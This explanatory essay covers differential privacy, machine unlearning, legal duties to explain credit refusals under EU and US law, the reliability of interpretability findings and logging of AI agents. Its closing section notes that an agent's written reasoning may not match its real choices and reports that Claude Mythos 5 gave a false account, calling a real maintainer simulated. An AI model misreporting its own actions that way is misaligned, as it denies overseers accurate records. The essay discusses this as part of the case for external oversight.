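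P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S) + δ

The bound must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The probabilities come from randomness that engineers deliberately add to training. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the factor e^ε isn't enough.

Suppose ε is 1, so e^ε is about 2.72, and δ is negligible. A borrower worries that an insurer will study the finished model and then refuse to cover them. If the chance of this is 10% when the lender leaves the borrower's record out, it is between 3.7% and 27.2% when the lender includes it.

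The same bound limits membership inference. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the borrower's record was in the data can never become more than 73% sure, because e/(1 + e) is 0.73. A test that wrongly flags 0.1% of other people can correctly flag at most 0.27% of those in the data. The test on OLMo 2 did ten times better, so a model trained with an ε of 1 for each passage would have to leak much less.

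To train a model this way, engineers usually change each step of gradient descent. In the training step described earlier, one borrower shifted the loan model's three weights by 0.3, 0.5 and 0. The combined length of those shifts is √(0.3² + 0.5²), or about 0.58. If the engineers limit this length to 0.1, the procedure shrinks the shifts to about 0.05, 0.09 and 0. It then adds up the shifts from a large batch of borrowers and adds random noise to the totals. The noise is large enough to hide whether any one borrower was in the batch, and the engineers calculate the total ε for all the steps.

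The guarantee follows from the training procedure, so nobody has to interpret the model. It holds even if an attacker reads every weight, has better interpretability tools than the developer, or combines the model with other data. Randomised smoothing similarly gives a guarantee about a classifier that nobody understands. Both guarantees first required a definition of the property that was exact and that people were willing to accept.

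An auditor still needs evidence that the developer followed the procedure, because the finished weights don't show whether anyone added the noise. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) studies how to check this during training. In its experiments with an ε of 2, trainers who secretly broke the rules in up to 50 steps gained little accuracy, so they would have little reason to cheat on that scale.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, has an ε of at most 2, but Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, explain that this protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate, and some documents could appear up to seven times. It allows a factor of e², or about 7.4, for information in one sequence, and e^14, or more than a million, for information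 in seven.

### What the guarantee costs

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy, on about a million samples of its training data and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model they compared had memorised some text. But VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without it, scored 39.8%. Sinha and colleagues say private training produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier.

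The loss of knowledge results partly from the definition of differential privacy. A training procedure can't distinguish a borrower's phone number from the date of an obscure battle when each appears only once, so it has to limit how much the model learns from either. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on invented facts. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With differential privacy at an ε of 13 or less, it didn't learn even facts that appeared 60 times in each pass.

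Models trained with differential privacy can make false claims about what they haven't learned, instead of leaving it out. When Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific subjects, an automated checker judged 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Human judges also found more unsupported claims in text from a model the researchers had fine-tuned with differential privacy. A hospital that chose such a model to protect patient records might therefore get less accurate medical summaries.

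Using more computation to train on larger batches can recover some of the lost accuracy, because the noise matters less in a larger batch. Each of VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides formulas for balancing computation, privacy and accuracy. Applying differential privacy only when fine-tuning an existing model reduces accuracy less, but leaves the original training data unprotected.

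### Removing data after training

Most existing models have no such guarantee, so developers who have to remove someone's data must change a model they have already trained. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data, called the forget set, without retraining the model from scratch.

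The ideal result is usually a model that behaves as if the developer had retrained it without the forget set. The lender could retrain its loan model this way, but retraining a large language model for every request would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate how removing the data would change the weights, but they are unreliable for large networks. A common alternative is to run gradient descent in reverse on the forget set, which raises the model's loss on that data, while training normally on other data to preserve the model's abilities.

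Such training may only suppress an answer, so that the model no longer gives it but still holds the information internally. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, reserve the word "deletion" for cases in which the information has gone from every layer. Researchers use several tests to look for what remains:

| Test | What the tester does | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
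| Output test | Asks about the forgotten data | The information may remain in the activations |
| Membership inference | Checks whether an attack does better than it would on a model retrained without the data | A stronger attack might succeed |
| Probe | Trains a decoder to read the information from the activations | A better decoder might find it |
| Relearning | Trains the model briefly on related data and checks whether the rest returns | Other training data might bring it back |

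Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model's activations can still contain a fact even when its outputs reveal nothing about it. Suppose one activation, h, is 5 for people born in Leeds and 0 for everyone else. The last layer gives "Leeds" a score of 1 + h and "York" a score of 3, so the model correctly answers "Leeds" for people born there. Unlearning then changes the score for "York" to 3 + h. The score for "York" is now always 2 higher, so the model gives "Leeds" a probability of 12% whoever the question is about. But h hasn't changed, so anyone who can read the activations can still find out who was born in Leeds.

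The researchers found the same pattern in real models. When asked what year Elton John said the presenter Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party, one model answered 2004 after unlearning, but a decoder trained on its activations a few layers earlier gave the correct year, 2005. In their relearning test, models unlearned with any of the existing methods recovered much of the forgotten news content after 75 steps of training on a small part of it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that unlearning hardly changed activations in the first two-thirds of the layers.

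Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained models to defeat such decoders at several layers at once. They compared these models with ones treated with SAM, an earlier method designed to resist relearning. After relearning, the new models reproduced 61% less of the forgotten news text word for word, but scored only 19% lower on knowledge of its content. Another method, *RepSelect* (2026), avoids changing the directions that relearning most easily restores. After relearning, its reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best alternative.

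Some tests for hidden information may exaggerate how much is left. Jang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to restore features for a forgotten class of image, such as birds. For each feature, they used the formula:

restored strength = unlearned strength + 10 × (original strength − unlearned strength)

If a feature had a strength of 3 in the original model and 1 after unlearning, the test sets it to 21. With most of the 12 methods tested, the classifier could then recognise birds again. But the test also raised accuracy on birds from 0% to over 99% in a classifier retrained without any bird pictures. Jang and colleagues attribute this to general features the model learned in its original training. The test also inserts and amplifies information from the original model, so I don't think a successful restoration shows that the unlearned model still held the forgotten data.

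### Looking for the weights that hold a memory

If researchers could find the weights that hold a memorised passage, they might be able to remove it without damaging anything else. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues looked for directions in a model's weights that matter to only a few texts. They measured curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction, and averaged it over many texts. The average is high for directions the model uses for many kinds of text and low for those it uses for a few memorised passages.

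Removing the low-curvature directions from three layers of a 7-billion-parameter model cut word-for-word recitation of memorised training text from 99.9% to 3.4%. It also cut recitation of famous historical quotations to 16.1%, compared with 60% for a rival method trained on examples of memorised text. The edited model kept nearly all its logical reasoning ability, but only 74–86% of its performance on factual recall and 66–74% on mathematics. In one problem about sheep, it wrote out the right steps but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

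This is good evidence that memorised text depends on partly separate directions, but the edit removes memorised text in bulk. A lender that has to delete one borrower's data needs to find that borrower's data specifically. To test whether existing methods can do this, *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) planted fictional people's data in weights chosen beforehand. It divided the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

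The researchers then measured whether unlearning had mainly changed the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On email addresses in the smaller of their two models, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, and a method that was given the location of those weights scored 0.915. SimNPO still suppressed the addresses almost as well. But when the researchers trained the models on other people's data and prompted them for the forgotten addresses again, the models leaked the fewest addresses under the method given the location, although SimNPO did equally well with phone numbers and driving licences.

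Knowing which weights held a person's data made removal more durable in some cases, but ordinary training doesn't confine that data to a chosen set of weights. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing attention heads reduced recitation even when the sets removed were quite different, which suggests that memorised text is spread widely. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that removing the weights that seemed to hold memorised pictures did not remove the pictures from image generators, but adjusting all the weights did.

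The weights that store memorised text may also support ordinary language ability. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 100 stories repeated 128 times each, or on 100 stories with random tokens attached. Removing the neurons linked to the memorised text did more damage when that text was a natural story. The researchers also proved, for a simplified model, that gradient descent favours solutions in which memorisation and general ability overlap.

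They therefore changed the training so that each repeated passage had its own set of neurons, active only when the model trained on that passage, while the other neurons learned from everything. Removing the passage-specific neurons after training closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and new text, and the model still predicted new text as well as a normally trained one. This worked in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, even when up to 10% of the passages were mislabeled. But a developer has to label the passages before training, so the method can't remove a borrower's data from an existing model.

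## Legal compliance and the duty to give reasons

Several legal duties apply to learned systems, including the duty to honor people's right to have their personal data erased. A system complies with the law if it meets these duties and the people responsible for it can show this to an authority such as a regulator or a court. Engineers can usually choose a definition of robustness or fairness that suits their purpose, but legislators define legal duties, often in vague words such as "meaningful". A loan model can therefore be lawful in one country and unlawful in another, or become unlawful when the law changes.

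The lender may have to give refused applicants reasons, keep technical records for a regulator, let its staff oversee and overrule the model, and avoid unlawful discrimination. These four main duties differ in how much knowledge of the model's internals they require.

| Duty | What the lender has to show | Does this need knowledge of the internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons owed to a person | Which facts decided this case, and how | Sometimes. The reasons must be the real ones, but running the model on altered inputs can often establish them |
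| Records owed to a regulator | How the developer designed, trained and tested the system | Mostly no, since these are facts about the developer's work |
| Oversight by staff | That staff can interpret the outputs and overrule them | Rarely. Staff need to know the system's limits and have the authority to act |
| No unlawful discrimination | How the system treats protected groups, and the justification for any difference | No for effects on groups. Possibly yes if the model may be inferring race or sex from other inputs |

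### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, concern systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) explains to leasing companies. If the loan model counts as an AI system under the Act, the company that develops it is the provider and the company that uses it is the deployer. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both.

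The provider has to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13* also requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions must describe any technical ability to explain outputs "where applicable", so this requirement doesn't oblige every provider to build an explanation tool.

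According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. An explanation beside each decision could help them interpret the output but worsen automation bias, as in the experiments where explanations made people accept wrong answers more often. A lender would have better evidence of oversight if it measured how often its staff caught planted mistakes.

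The technical records have to cover a long list of subjects, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Annex IV* sets out. They include:

- the system's general logic, what its designers wanted it to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters
- where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it
- the tests, with signed and dated reports, including measures of potentially discriminatory impacts
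- the oversight measures, and the changes made to the system during its life

A page could cover the loan model's logic, but "general logic" is much vaguer for a large network. The provider could describe the architecture and training objective, or try to explain the mechanism behind particular outputs. The annex doesn't mention circuits, features or any other finding from inside a network.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a separate right for people affected by a decision to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

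In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of these provisions, without changing their wording, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 13 and 14 and the duty to keep the Annex IV records were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Smaller companies will be able to file their records on a simplified form.

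Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It may have little effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a plain reading, a lender that used its model unchanged from 2026 onwards might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Retraining would change every weight in the loan model but not its design, so lawyers could argue over whether it ends the exemption.

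The penalties are also uneven. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the amended text, a company that breaches any of a set list of duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 86 isn't on that list, but member states must still set penalties for any breach of the Act, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority.

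### Reasons under European data protection law

The GDPR already gives many refused applicants a right to reasons. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions when, for example, a contract requires it, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system.

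The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A woman could not get a mobile phone contract because an algorithm had rated her financially unreliable, and the credit-assessment company refused to explain the result, partly to protect its trade secrets. The Court held that she had a genuine right to an explanation. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from Europe's main consumer organisation, quotes the Court's requirement to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles" that produced the actual result.

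The Court also said that such an explanation can't just be a complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation, because most people couldn't understand either. It could be enough to tell the person the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. If the company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

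BEUC argues that what an explanation should contain depends on why the person needs it. Someone who wants to correct a mistake needs to see the data, while someone who suspects discrimination needs to know which factors counted. BEUC applies the same reasoning to Article 86, which also uses the word "meaningful", and wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked. BEUC campaigned for Article 86, however, and the judgment concerned only the GDPR.

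The two rights cover different decisions. Article 22 covers decisions made without real human involvement, although the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes on the basis of a system's output, but it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A refusal the loan model issues automatically therefore falls under the GDPR. If a loan officer considers the score along with other evidence and then refuses, the applicant may have to wait for Article 86 to take effect.

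### Notices of refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, long before anyone used neural networks for credit decisions, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require them to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

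For credit scoring systems, the official commentary on Regulation B requires that the reasons a lender gives be factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. To choose the reasons, the lender may find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the cut-off. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

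According to the commentary, a lender doesn't have to explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. An American applicant is sure to learn the main factors, but may learn much less about what would have changed the result than the European Court requires.

### Unlawful discrimination

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or national origin. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination.

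The loan model's use of years at the address could lead to a disparate impact claim, because it gives recent immigrants fewer points. A claimant would first show the difference in approval rates. The lender would answer that the input helps predict repayment, and the claimant could then point to a less harmful model that serves the lender's purpose equally well. Such a model may exist, because models can rely on different inputs and be equally accurate, so one might match the lender's model without using years at the address. Neither side needs to look inside the model to make this argument, but both need to know each applicant's group.

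Disparate treatment depends on why the lender treated someone differently. If the lender chose the address as a cover for excluding immigrants, its emails would be better evidence than the model's weights. Examining the model's internals becomes useful when nobody chose the cue, for example when a language model infers a candidate's race from a college on a CV. The internal edits that reduced hiring gaps are evidence that a model can act on such an inference.

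The federal government has been moving away from disparate impact. In April 2025, an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed removing disparate impact from it, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise such claims. But states have their own laws. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts, including an allegation that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

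The EU has made it easier to look for discrimination. A lender can compare approval rates by ethnicity only if it knows people's ethnicity, which the GDPR normally prevents it from recording. A new Article 4a of the AI Act, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, allows companies to process such sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The company must show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be good enough. It must also secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The new version also covers deployers and other AI systems, whereas the earlier one covered only providers of high-risk systems.

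### One refusal and two explanations

The refused applicant has an income of $40,000, has lived at the same address for one year and has missed one payment. The applicant scored 13, below the 20 needed for approval. Years at the address had by far the largest Shapley share, −10, so the short residence is the main reason for the refusal.

The lender could also give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to approval. The applicant needed seven more points. Each year at the address adds two points, so a total of 4.5 years there would have been enough. Each $10,000 of income adds four, so an income of $57,500 would also have been enough. A clean payment record would have added only five points, but a clean record and one more year at the address would have brought the score to the required 20.

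Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2017. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what they would have to change to succeed next time. Their method searches for an altered input x′ that minimises:

λ × (model's output for x′ − desired output)² + distance from x to x′

A large λ forces the output to reach the desired value, and the second term keeps the change small. The search uses only the model's outputs, so a company can run it on a network whose internal workings nobody understands.

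The distance is usually the sum of the changes in the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies between people. Suppose income typically varies by $10,000 and time at the address by three years. Adding $17,500 of income then counts as a change of 1.75, and adding 3.5 years at the address counts as about 1.17, so the search returns the change in years. If time at the address typically varied by only 1.5 years, the second change would count as about 2.33, and the search would return the change in income. Both explanations are true of the model, and whoever chooses the distance determines which one the applicant receives.

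The attribution and the counterfactual satisfy different laws:

| Law | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Probably enough, since it names the principal reasons and uses one of the approved comparisons | Risky alone, because the income version leaves out the main reason |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Useful for showing which data mattered, if the lender puts it in plain words | Close to what the Court suggested, if the lender also says which data it used |
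| Article 86 of the AI Act | Covers the main elements of the decision but not the system's role in the procedure | The same |
| Discrimination law | Doesn't show the effect on any group | Doesn't show the effect on any group |

A lender that operates in both places could send both explanations and say whether a person reviewed the decision. It should also list the values it used. If the applicant has lived at the address for five years but a clerk typed 1, the correct score is 21, and the applicant can spot the mistake without understanding anything about the model.

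However, a counterfactual doesn't guarantee approval. If the applicant comes back three and a half years later, the lender may have retrained the model, and the old advice may be wrong.

### How far two analysts would agree

Anyone can easily check an explanation of the loan model by redoing the arithmetic. Providers of large networks might instead file findings from mechanistic interpretability. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same network would file the same statement.

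The study used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a standard task in the field. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers look for the circuit that does this. In this study, a circuit was a subset of the 32,491 connections between the model's parts.

An analyst has to make many choices along the way. Mahale varied seven of them:

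- how to rank the connections by importance
- what to put in place of the activations an analyst removes
- how to alter the prompts for comparison
- how to measure whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour
- how good a circuit must be before the analyst accepts it
- which wording of the prompts to use
- which random sample of prompts to use

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale set the analysis plan before starting. One of the seven ranking methods crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the standard for acceptance. The other 7,561 each produced one, which a fixed program translated into a statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV. Each statement gave the circuit's rough size and whether the early, middle or late layers of the network mattered most.

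Mahale then calculated the flip rate, which is the chance that two different combinations lead to different statements:

flip rate = 1 − [sum over statements c of n_c × (n_c − 1)] / [N × (N − 1)]

N is the number of combinations, and n_c is the number that led to statement c. If six analysts out of ten say "early layers" and four say "late layers", the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 53%.

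In the experiment it was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that a large circuit mainly in the early layers was responsible. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that a small circuit in the late layers was responsible. A regulator who received both would have two incompatible accounts of how the same model does the same task.

Some of the other disagreements are milder, since two statements count as different even if they name the same layers and differ only on the circuit's size. Mahale therefore repeated the calculation under stricter conditions:

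| Condition | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 73.2% |
| Both analysts measure success in the same way | 59.4% |
| The statement leaves out the circuit's size | 57.3% |
| The statement leaves out size, and both circuits are the same size | 27.1% |

The last figure is the fairest measure of disagreement about where the behaviour happens. Although it is far below the headline figure, more than a quarter of such pairs would still point to different parts of the network. Agreeing on how to measure success reduced disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, while the random sample of prompts made little difference.

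The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. That might be harmless if the circuits all did the same job, but they succeeded on different prompts, with an agreement score of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The circuits did contain some information, because among circuits of the same size, the statements changed for 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for circuits chosen at random.

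Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether such evidence is fit to file:

share of combinations that support the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. If α is 5%, 10% or 20%, the most common statement would need the support of 95%, 90% or 80% of the combinations, but it had only 41.1%. Even the simplest statement for an affected person, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9%. A regulator could apply the rule without deciding which settings are correct, because the provider has to declare the defensible settings and report how many agree.

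Passing the rule wouldn't show that a statement is true. In the experiment, every circuit with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so did every random circuit of that size, because circuits that large involve nearly every part of the model. A provider whose settings always produced large circuits could pass easily with a statement that contains almost no information. The rule therefore needs a comparison with random circuits, which Mahale made but did not include in the protocol.

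The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale says that nobody has tested whether the result holds at a larger scale. A second test, on Pythia-160m, is planned. The figures also give every combination equal weight, although real analysts would tend to choose the popular ones. One of the four measures of success had 0.3% of its combinations discarded and another had 77.9%, so a single measure accounts for 52% of the results. The 73.2% therefore describes this grid of settings, not the chance that two real auditors would disagree. It is still a good reason not to accept a single circuit as legal evidence without asking what other settings would have shown.

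### Explanations between opposed parties

Mahale's analysts are honest, but they disagree because the method leaves them so many choices. A company that has to justify a decision against someone can exploit those choices. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues argued that explanations produced after the fact fail in such situations, which they call adversarial. A developer debugging a model wants the truth about it, but a lender explaining a refusal wants the applicant to accept the decision, and the applicant wants grounds to contest it.

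The argument starts from the fact that a complicated model has no single correct explanation, because the explanation varies with the method and its settings. The company chooses both, so it can choose the explanation that suits it best. The applicant can't check this without access to the model. A regulator with full access could check it, but could also test the model directly for discrimination or errors, and would then have little need for the company's explanation.

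In the loan model, this can happen without any false statement. Suppose the lender prefers not to mention the address because it worries about claims from immigrants. It compares the refused applicant with other people who have recently moved, who average $60,000 in income, one year at the address, one missed payment and a score of 21. The applicant scored 13, and the whole eight-point difference comes from income, so the attribution for years at the address is zero. The lender can add that an income of $57,500 would have been enough. Both explanations are correct, but neither mentions the input that lowered the applicant's score most compared with applicants in general.

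Regulation B already limits lenders' freedom in choosing which reasons to give for a credit decision. Its commentary specifies which groups to use for comparison and forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason. A law can therefore reduce that freedom by fixing the method in advance, at least for a scoring formula in which each input earns a separate number of points. Fixing the method is harder for a deep network, where the inputs interact and several methods are defensible.

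Bordt and colleagues' objection is strongest when an explanation is supposed to prove that the company behaved properly. It is weaker when explanations are used to find mistakes in the data, because applicants can compare the listed facts with their own records. The objection also doesn't account for how complaints begin. A regulator can't test every model for every fault, but an applicant who learns that their address counted against them can give the regulator a reason to investigate that model. For this purpose, the explanation only has to be specific enough to suggest what to check.

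### Standards for analysts and records for agents

If the problem is that analysts have too much freedom, the interpretability field could agree on rules that limit it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for such rules. Its main example is two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found both partly right, but the experimental methods of the first two had made their results impossible to compare.

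Lan and colleagues propose an open platform where researchers would publish replications, failed attempts and criticisms that don't fit into a normal paper. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines, and auditors would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Some early guidelines restate familiar checks, such as comparisons with random networks. Another guideline is to repeat activation patching with several kinds of altered prompt. Lan and colleagues cite precedents in other fields, such as biologists' minimum reporting standards for experiments on gene activity.

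This would help with honest disagreement, and it could restrain a company with a stake in the result if somebody else wrote the rules. But Mahale's results suggest that the rules would have to be detailed, because holding any one choice fixed left most of the disagreement in place. Lan and colleagues warn against relying on an audit system before it has been tested and refined, and they note that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong. Their proposal is a plan for building standards, so a provider can't yet cite those standards in a filing.

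For AI agents, evidence about the whole process may matter more than an explanation of one output, which would miss most of the steps. Suppose an agent handles the whole loan application. It fetches a credit report, summarises the applicant's letter, runs the loan model, asks a clerk for approval and sends the refusal. If the agent fetched the report of another person with the same name, every later step could be reasonable and the decision would still be wrong.

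Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, expect legal compliance for such agents to depend mainly on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes. They consider this more useful than the agent's written reasoning, which may not match what determined its actions. A record of the loan agent's work would contain the name and date of birth it searched for, the report it received, the values it passed to the loan model, the score, and what the clerk saw before approving the refusal. An investigator could use this record to find the mistaken identity without examining the agent's activations.

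The AI Act gives little specific guidance on AI agents. Syed and colleagues point out that the 2026 amendments mention "agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, which they believe is the term's first appearance in binding EU law. No article defines an agent or adjusts any duty to the number of steps it takes without human involvement. There is also no standard format for logs of agents' actions.

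Such logs show what an agent did and what information it had, but not why it chose one action over another or whether it would do the same again. The software around the agent has to write them, because an agent that writes its own account can leave things out or give false justifications, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it described a real maintainer as simulated. A log of loan applications also contains personal data, so the lender has to decide how long to keep it and who may read it.
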